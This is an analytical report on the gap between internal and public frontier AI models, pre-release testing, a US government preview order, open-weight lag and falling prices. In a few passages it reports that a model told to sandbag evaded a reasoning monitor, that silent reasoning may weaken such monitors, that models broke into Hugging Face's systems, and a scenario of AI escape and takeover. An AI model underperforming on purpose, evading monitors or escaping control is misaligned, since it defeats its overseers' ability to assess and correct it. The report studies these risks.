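If the pace of progress doubled, a company would have to cut a 105-day delay to about 52 days to keep the gap between its public and internal models at four points. If its testing schedule stayed fixed, its public models would fall further behind its internal ones as progress accelerated.

The effect on time horizons is larger. With horizons doubling every 131 days, the best horizon grows 1.7-fold in 105 days. If the doubling time fell to 66 days, the best horizon would triple over the same period.

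The gap between a company's internal and public models depends on how long it holds each version, and it also grows between releases. Suppose a company improves its internal model steadily, holds each new version for 30 days and releases one every 60 days. Its customers are 30 days behind its staff just after a release and 90 days behind just before the next one. If the internal model improves by 14 points a year, the gap ranges from 1.2 to 3.5 points. At 28 points a year, it ranges from 2.3 to 6.9.

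These are averages, and progress inside a company is uneven. When a developer trains its first model in a larger tier, the gap can widen by several points in a day. The calculation also can't detect a small gap in practice, because a 13-day delay corresponds to half a point, while a single frontier model's score is uncertain by about three points.

### Whether the gap is widening

Acharya and Delaney argue that companies increasingly have internal models well ahead of their public ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that safety testing and government restrictions could widen this gap if they delay only the public release, because the company can meanwhile use the withheld model to build the next one.

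Measured in points of progress, the gap between unreleased and public models was slightly smaller in 2026 than in 2022, although the delay was only half as long. GPT-4 took about seven months to reach the public. Epoch's earlier analysis put progress around that time at about eight points a year, so that delay amounted to about 4.7 points. The Mythos class took three and a half months, which amounted to 4.0 points at the industry's faster recent rate.

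If Anthropic was instead improving at the 29 points a year implied by METR's graph, the 105 days were worth 8.3 points, about three-quarters more than GPT-4's delay. The comparison also understates the Mythos class's delay relative to GPT-4's, because it counts from internal use for the Mythos class and from the end of pretraining for GPT-4. A widening gap is therefore quite plausible, but two models from different companies are very weak evidence of a trend.

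Anthropic's delay mattered less for the public as a whole than for Anthropic's customers. People who could use only Claude had to wait 105 days. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI. If the February version of Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5 on that index, the public had a roughly equal model within 58 days.

Developers are holding back dangerous skills for longer than general ones, and in some cases they have no plan to release them to everyone. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol became public 135 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and even then its safeguards blocked some of its ability to exploit flaws. A single number for the gap between internal access and public release would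 hide this difference between dangerous and general skills.

The export-control order is also a poor example of a widening gap. It applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, so it probably slowed some work inside the company too. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that the order may have delayed internal use, though not the development of new models.

### Whether competition has shortened the delay

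If rivalry is forcing companies to release sooner, the delays should be getting shorter and the releases should cluster. The releases did cluster in November, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched leading models between the 9th and the 18th. At least one of these companies was probably watching the others. But a company can move a launch by a few days to respond to a rival without cutting months from its testing.

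The delays themselves, measured from limited release or announcement to public release, are less supportive. They were 13 days, one day, 13 days, about two weeks and zero days. OpenAI's fell from 13 days to one to zero, while Google's stayed at about two weeks. Google had a strong reason to hurry with Argon, which Mills describes as arriving after a long gap at the top of Google's range, but it still gave the model to cybersecurity partners first.

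OpenAI's shorter delays may have little to do with competition. The government had asked for the limited release of GPT-5.6, so part of the drop from 13 days to one could reflect a different arrangement with officials. GPT-6.2 Astra was also a new version in an existing tier, so it probably needed less new safety work than the first Astra.

The bigger problem is that a company can shorten the visible delay between announcement and release without releasing anything sooner. Suppose it tests two models for 30 days each. It announces the first on day 17 and the second on day 29, and releases each on day 30. The visible delay falls from 13 days to one, but the public waits equally long for both models. OpenAI's restricted internal period for GPT-6 Astra came before the announcement, which may partly explain the shorter visible delay.

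Competition can also shorten the public's wait when a rival releases a similar model first, as OpenAI did in April with GPT-5.5 Pro. But if one company developed a much better model than its rivals had, the public would have to wait for that company's own release, and the date when its staff first used the model would matter much more. METR's timeline shows that Anthropic can supply such dates, and publishing one with every model would make both claims much easier to test.

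## The checks before release, and whether delay helps

A finished model can face five obstacles before public release: the developer's own risk tests, outside evaluators, safeguards, a government preview and a shortage of chips. The developer controls most of them. The main exception so far is the US government, which in June 2026 used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

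| Check | Who decides | How long it takes | What can hold up a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk tests | The developer's leadership | Days to weeks | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards |
| Outside evaluators | The developer, which sets their access and weighs their findings | Three working days to about four weeks | Findings that worry the developer |
| Safeguards | The developer | Weeks to build and attack | A reliable way around them |
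| Government preview | Formally the developer | Up to 30 days, then a partner phase | A government request or order |
| Serving capacity | The developer | Until enough chips are free | Too few chips for the expected demand |

### The developer's own tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a goal.

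In early August, after a few days of test results, OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it, but that the new safeguards were good enough for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The launch began two days later, about four weeks after the first warning.

Some of the tests take a long time. OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened web browser while experts supervised but gave no advice. Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack that worked on a version without some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

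OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. So the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. Even so, the tests helped delay OpenAI's most important product of the year by several weeks.

A model might also hide what it can do, which is a harder problem. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides abilities on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

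### How long outside testers get

Developers also give some models to outside evaluators before launch. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published testing durations, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking only some entries by hand.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
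| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind. METR's access to GPT-5 would just meet that minimum if it lasted until launch day. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6. Developers often don't publish how long testers had, so the typical window could be longer or shorter than in these cases.

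Windows this short are a growing problem because better models need longer tests. METR's standard time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks. A 41-hour run like Astra's browser attack would fit into three days only once. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they still have to read the results, and a new kind of behaviour may need a new kind of experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take a long time to develop. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

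The UK institute had a similar problem with Astra. It found that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing out any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain may come from problems Astra had seen in training. If the gain is real, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning has less to read. The institute couldn't complete the tests that would have helped show whether Astra can get past such monitors while doing long tasks with tools. OpenAI published this limitation with the launch.

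Testers also usually get an earlier version of the model than customers do. A late round of training could make the model safer or more capable, and the published findings wouldn't show it.

### Safeguards and serving capacity

Safeguards can bring a launch forward, because a company can release most of a model's abilities while it withholds the dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 was released this way. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, mainly on cybersecurity and biology, in under 5% of sessions. The share varied widely between users, from a security researcher who might have had the older model answering all day to a novelist who never did.

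OpenAI relies more on refusals, with exceptions for people it has vetted. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that required writing code to prove a software flaw is exploitable. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, Astra completed 92%. The September release date is therefore the wrong date to use for when the public got Astra's hacking ability.

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

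Monitoring also takes up chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring during training and evaluation adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If monitoring customers' requests adds the same percentage, chips that could have served 120 people can serve 100.

A shortage of chips is more likely to limit a launch than to stop it. The developer can start with subscribers on its most expensive plans, cap daily use or charge more. OpenAI opened Astra to subscribers on $100 plans before those on $20 plans, which could be because chips were scarce or because OpenAI wanted people to upgrade.

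### The 30-day government preview

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

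The order counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public usually gets access after the partners and so can wait longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners two weeks of access before the public release, the public would wait 44 days. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year on the ECI, the frontier moves 1.7 points in that time. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days for the government alone.

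The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this to reporters two days later but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House showed the document to selected companies, but not to most smaller and open-source developers. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had since asked for its publication. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not know. It is known to leave out open models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

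Astra is the clearest example of government testing since then. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would let government agencies test the model, and Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the US government was among the first testers with full access to its hacking abilities. The dates would fit a 30-day preview, but OpenAI could also have arranged the tests outside the framework.

It is harder to tell what happened with later models. The NSA has a central role in the testing programme, but its deputy director didn't say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Google gave Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon to cybersecurity partners about two weeks before releasing them to the public, which looks like the order's partner phase but could equally have been Google's own caution. OpenAI announced and released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day,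 so any preview must have come before the announcement.

### Whether the voluntary scheme works as a licence

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance". The dispute is about what would happen to a company that refused to take part.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company could safely refuse. Ten days after signing the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. A government testing centre was reviewing the models at the time, and Altman had discussed the launch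 with the commerce secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026). In July the press reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advises companies, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up classified tests and a review window that the government manages. Fenwick, another law firm, adds that the government is an important customer for many AI companies, which gives them another reason to cooperate.

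The think tank is right that the scheme is less optional than its text suggests. But the think tank's best evidence comes from June and July, before the framework existed, so it shows government pressure rather than how the framework works. By contrast, when OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If a company declined a preview, launched a covered model and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

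In some ways the current arrangement is worse for developers than a licence. A normal licensing system has published standards, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't prepare for it, which is why Stan describes the secrecy as an advantage for the large companies. But a proper licence would be difficult to design. Just Security contrasts AI with drugs, which have a fixed formula that scientists can test. A model's behaviour changes with further training, how people use it and the systems it connects to, and experts still disagree about how to test for some kinds of harm.

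### What state and European law require

California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before such a developer publicly releases a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, it must publish a report on the model's catastrophic risks, its evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, contains the same requirements. The EU AI Act by default treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. To offer one in the EU, a developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft.

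None of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model and send summaries to California's emergency services office. New York's law follows California's closely and probably does the same. The EU's duties depend on a developer putting a model on the European market, so they have much less effect on a model that never leaves the company.

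### What a delay can buy

The simplest argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tools. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited Astra to businesses for this reason. During one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when the launch began.

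This head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model from someone else. GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting flaws, became public 135 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. Sol had safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the American framework doesn't cover such models. Delaying the best closed model therefore helps defenders most when its rivals are far behind.

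Delay also gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the time when OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Not all of that improvement came from the extra weeks, but a company that finds a weakness before launch can fix it before anyone exploits it.

Allowing more time for testing would hold back the capability of released models only slightly. Giving the UK institute 20 business days with Opus 4.6 instead of three would have added about three and a half weeks. The frontier rises by about 0.9 ECI points in that time, or 1.8 if progress is twice as fast, and either figure is within the error on a single model's score. The commercial effect could be much larger, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched leading models within nine days of each other in November.

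### What happens inside during a delay

The main argument against delaying public release is that it does nothing about the models a company uses internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a company that gives a new model to its own staff, uses it to help build a better one, and then either releases the better model or uses it internally to build the next. If the first model has harmful goals, or secretly serves a small group of people, it could pass this on to its successor. A safety test just before public release would come too late to prevent that.

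The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with goals of its own. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, but the post argues that people would have to intervene before the leaders start deferring.

According to the post, refusing to release a dangerous model is unlikely to work if the model is far better than people at many things. Such a model might behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. It might also be so useful that competition pushes the company to release it.

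The post's other objections apply even if the model's goals are fine. While a company withholds its best model, a small number of people have abilities that nobody else has. Outsiders can't study the model, use it for safety research or learn from experience what it can do. Giving it to a few partners provides only some of the benefits of a public release.

How soon this matters depends on how much research the internal models do. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August, with people supervising. That share is large enough to take the argument seriously, but well short of the full automation in the scenario. The post describes the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos as quite low, and tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

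Delaying every release by the same amount keeps the public further behind the company, but it doesn't expose society to larger jumps. If a company releases a model every three months and holds each for 60 days, the public still gets a new model every three months. At 14 ECI points a year, each is 3.5 points better than the last, the same as without the delay. The jumps get larger if the company skips releases or holds each model longer than the one before. With one release a year, the jump would be 14 points.

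### Slowing development as well as release

The post's tentative recommendation is not to delay public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The effect on the gap between internal and public models is easy to estimate:

added gap = ECI points per year × (days of release delay − days of development lost) / 365

If a company delays release by 28 days and keeps working at full speed, the gap grows by 1.1 points at the usual rate of progress. If it loses 14 days of development during the delay, the gap grows by half as much, and if it loses all 28, the gap doesn't grow.

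OpenAI came fairly close to this last summer. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also paused some internal work with Astra and restricted staff access at first. So a leading company can slow internal work as well as release, at least for a few weeks. But smaller-scale training continued, so OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks of progress, while Astra's release slipped by several weeks. The gap between its internal and public models probably still grew, though by less than if OpenAI had delayed only the release.

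A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its rivals. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, Axios reports. An agreement between companies, such as the capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, would reduce the risk of falling behind. It would need a way to check compliance, because outsiders can see when a release is late but not whether training has slowed, and the account of OpenAI's pause comes from OpenAI itself.

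The post raises several doubts about the recommendation. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but the author is unsure about the medium term. Public models also help other companies do AI research or train their own models on the outputs, which could speed up the whole field. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of early release. Internal use might help a company learn whether a model is safe, although the author would rather it learned this from less sensitive work than AI research. Accepting a delay to public release could also make companies and governments more willing to delay internal use later.

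These doubts matter most when the danger is misuse. A model that can attack software becomes much more dangerous when criminals can use it, so delaying its release by a few weeks makes sense even if the company keeps working. If the danger is that a model will corrupt the research that produces its successor, delaying only the public release does not protect against it.

Once models can do most AI research, the author would have companies release each model publicly before using it for their own research, the reverse of the usual order. With a model like Mythos, that would have given the public a powerful hacking tool before most defenders had prepared. Releasing a version with safeguards, like Fable 5, would have avoided some of that risk, but Anthropic's staff would also have had to wait for the safeguards before using the model in their research.

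## How fast a released capability becomes cheap and downloadable

After a capability becomes public, cheaper models and open-weight models start to match it. For either kind, the capability lag is the time from the first public model that reached a given score to the first cheap or open-weight model that did. An open-weight model counts from the day anyone could download its weights.

### Three open-weight models

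The table applies this method to three models in Epoch AI's September ECI data, each the best open-weight model when it came out. The last column shows how the lag varies across the 90% interval for the open-weight model's score.

| Open-weight model | ECI (90% interval) | Weights available | First closed model at that score | Lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8) | 20 January 2025 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days | 34 days |
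| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 (149.3 to 152.0) | 7 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 140 days | 140 to 243 days |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7 to 159.7) | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 144 days | 95 to 228 days |

Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page counting down to the release, gave the same date. Epoch lists the release date as 16 July, which would make the lag 133 days, but nobody could download the model then.

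DeepSeek published R1's weights at launch. The date when GLM-5.1's weights became available is less certain, because Epoch AI's May data list 7 April as the release date but leave the model's accessibility blank. Any error probably makes little difference, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which the same data list as open-weight, came out 13 days after GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and scored slightly higher.

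### Which score to fix

R1 scored three points below o1, so its 34 days is the lag in reaching that lower score rather than in matching o1. The first open-weight model to match o1's score was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, 220 days after o1.

GLM-5.1 shows the same difference. It came 140 days after a closed model reached the same score, 150.9, but open-weight models took 243 days to reach GPT-5's score of 150. Epoch's data end on 13 August 2026, 161 days after GPT-5.4 Pro's release, and no open-weight model had matched its score of 158.6 by then.

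When an open-weight model sets a new record, its lag behind closed models is always shortest at its own score. R1 was also the first open-weight model to pass o1-mini's score, 130 days after o1-mini's release. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, plots each open-weight model at its own score, so its lags are somewhat short. A company that wants to know when it could replace a particular closed model should measure the lag at that model's score instead.

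Small errors in a score can change the lag by months because closed models improve in steps. If Kimi K3's true score is 159.7, the first closed model to reach it was GPT-5.5 Pro in April, but if it is 154.7, the first was GPT-5.2 Pro the previous December. R1's lag is less stable than it looks, because the range in the table allows only for error in the open-weight model's score. If R1 were at the bottom of its interval and o1-mini at the top of its own, the lag would be 130 days.

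Refitting the index can also change which open-weight model counts as the first to match GPT-5. In May, Epoch scored GLM-5.1 at 149.9, just below GPT-5, which made Kimi K2.6 the first, after 256 days. The lag is about eight months either way.

### The average lag

A lag measured on release day is also shorter than the lag users experience later. R1 remained the best open-weight model on the ECI until 28 May 2025, when o1 had been out for 162 days.

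Epoch AI allows for this by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives four months. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of bootstrap refits of the index.

This test is generous, because a model that loses 94% of the comparisons still passes. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was eight ECI points, and the frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to rise that far.

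Epoch earlier estimated the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so it may have grown slightly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. A model that far behind can still do damage. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in its cybersecurity index, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

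### Running a model at home

A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts its weights at 1.56 terabytes. A top consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take nearly 50 of them just to hold the model. Most people who use K3 will therefore pay a company to run it for them.

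Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* lists four measures that support this result, including a science test and a ranking based on human votes.

More recent ECI scores suggest that a year is now closer to the minimum lag. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 in April 2026, 471 days after o1 passed that level. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a model of similar size, scored 145.0 twelve days later, 363 days after o3. Given the uncertainty interval on Qwen's score, its lag could be anywhere from eight to 16 months. Users generally have to compress either model to fit it on one card, for example by storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16, which usually makes it slightly worse.

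### Falling prices

The fall in price is clearest for a customer who needs only a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴), a fall of about 13-fold.

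The price of a capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye's main example comes from the fast stage. A model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. (They call it o3, but Epoch's data give that date for o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a fall of nearly 100-fold a year. That rate would be a poor guide to what an older capability will cost next year.

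Other ways of measuring prices show much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusting for quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also adjusts list prices for speed and other features, and gives more weight to heavily used models.

| What the price measures | Source | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
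| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | Down 92% |
| A token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Down about 70% |
| A token, adjusted for capability | Zhu | Down 52% |
| The average token customers bought | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Down 17% |
| A token from the same model | Zhu | Down 10% |
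| A completed task | Zhu | No longer falling |

These results are compatible because they describe different customers. Roodman and Bye's customer always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Most real customers don't, and many move up to newer reasoning models, which use far more tokens per task. Zhu found that this increase in tokens had cancelled out the fall in price per token. The 13-fold figure is the most relevant one for forecasting what today's best capability will cost, but it could be badly wrong for forecasting a company's AI bill.

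OpenAI's autumn releases are a recent example of a fast decline in cost. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, cost $3.26 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than Astra at $0.72 per task. By 17 November, 75 days after Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost. Extrapolating that rate would give an absurd forecast of a roughly ten-thousand-fold fall in a year. Astra launched at the high price of a new top tier, and most of the saving came from moving to a cheaper tier.

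### Why the newest tier stays expensive

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra in September. By November, the newest models in both tiers cost $8 per million input tokens, only 20% less.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a job that requires reading two million tokens and writing 100,000. The job costs $25 at Fable 5's launch price, before any discount for repeated input, and $5 at GPT-6.2 Sol's price. Many customers will pay the extra $20 if the better model saves an hour of an engineer's time, so a company with the best model has little reason to cut its price until a rival matches it. Larger models also generally cost more to run because they need more computation for each token.

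The price of a particular model often stays the same until a better one replaces it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after their introductory prices ended. In OpenAI's Sol tier, new versions lowered the cost per task from $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

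Meanwhile, the best available model can become more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A laboratory that always wants the strongest model may pay more this year, even though a school should expect to pay much less for an AI tutor as good as last year's.

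### What makes old capabilities cheap

Better training can give a model the same ability with fewer parameters or less reasoning. On Artificial Analysis' coding tests, GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher. Using fewer tokens offset Astra's much higher price per token, so the two models cost about the same to run.

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The large model works through many problems, the developer keeps the good solutions, and the small model learns to reproduce them. Learning from a finished solution takes much less computation than finding one by trial and error. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had trained this way. A rival can do the same if it can collect enough of a public model's answers, so releasing a model may itself shorten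 the lag.

Cheaper chips explain a smaller part of the decline. Roodman and Bye say the price of a fixed score has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, the price of compute fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and other causes account for the remaining factor of about 8.5. This may understate hardware's contribution, because running a model also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

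Competition then determines how much of the saving customers get. In November, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index at a third of the cost per task. Open-weight models add to the pressure to cut prices, because any company with enough chips can sell access to them. But investors may be subsidizing some low prices, which could rise again if AI companies need to make a profit.

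### What an equal score leaves out

Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the general index, but on the coding index it scored five points below Astra and three below GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis traced most of the drop from GPT-6.1 Sol to questions about existing code, where the new model more often left out key facts. A programmer who switched from Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol to save 85% could get noticeably worse answers.

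Epoch's average lag is also more likely to be too short than too long, because it leaves out unreleased closed models and because developers of open-weight models seem to train harder for public benchmarks.

Price estimates are even more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. Benchmark data that is good enough to rank models may therefore be too weak to show how fast their prices are falling.

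### Access and use

Many people who could use AI at work still don't use it often. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), found that 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures don't show how many users have a frontier model, and Gallup's 53% includes any employee who uses a free chatbot a few times a year.

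Some companies deliberately choose models behind the frontier. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of American companies using Chinese open-weight models. They attribute the trend to low prices, good performance and easy customisation. These companies evidently accept being several months behind the frontier in exchange for a model they can adapt.

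The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work, but warn that removing them from American companies would take years. If so, businesses may still be running today's open-weight models long after better ones are free to download.

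## Forecasting the next one to three years

The simplest forecast extends a fitted trend and adds a prediction interval, the range in which the next observation should fall with a stated probability if the trend holds. Epoch AI did this with its ECI data of 1 September 2026. Its line for reasoning models reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026 (90% interval 165.2 to 175.0) and 170.0 on 1 January 2027 (166.2 to 176.4).

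### What the interval covers

The interval applies to the next model to take the lead. If a company releases a record-breaking model on 1 January, the model's score should fall between 166.2 and 176.4 nine times out of ten. The interval doesn't apply to releases that set no record, or to the best model available that day, which will probably be several weeks old.

Epoch allowed for two kinds of error. The scores are uncertain, so the line fitted to them is too, and Epoch's 500 bootstrap refits each give a slightly different line. New models also scatter around any line, so Epoch gave each refit a spread based on how far that refit's record-holders fell from its line. Epoch then pooled the 500 distributions and kept the middle 90%.

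On 3 December the interval extends 3.6 points below the line and 6.2 above it. This is probably because the oldest scores are more likely to be too high and several of the newest too low. The interval for o1-mini, for instance, runs 3.7 points below its score but only 1.4 above. Many of the refitted lines are therefore steeper than the central one.

Neither kind of error includes a change in the trend itself. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the upper limit of Epoch's interval for the non-reasoning line was about 138. Its score of 136.6 was within the interval, so the first sign of a much faster trend looked like an ordinary good result. Only o1, three months later, was clearly above the interval, at 142.7 against an upper limit of 139.

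### Checking the projection

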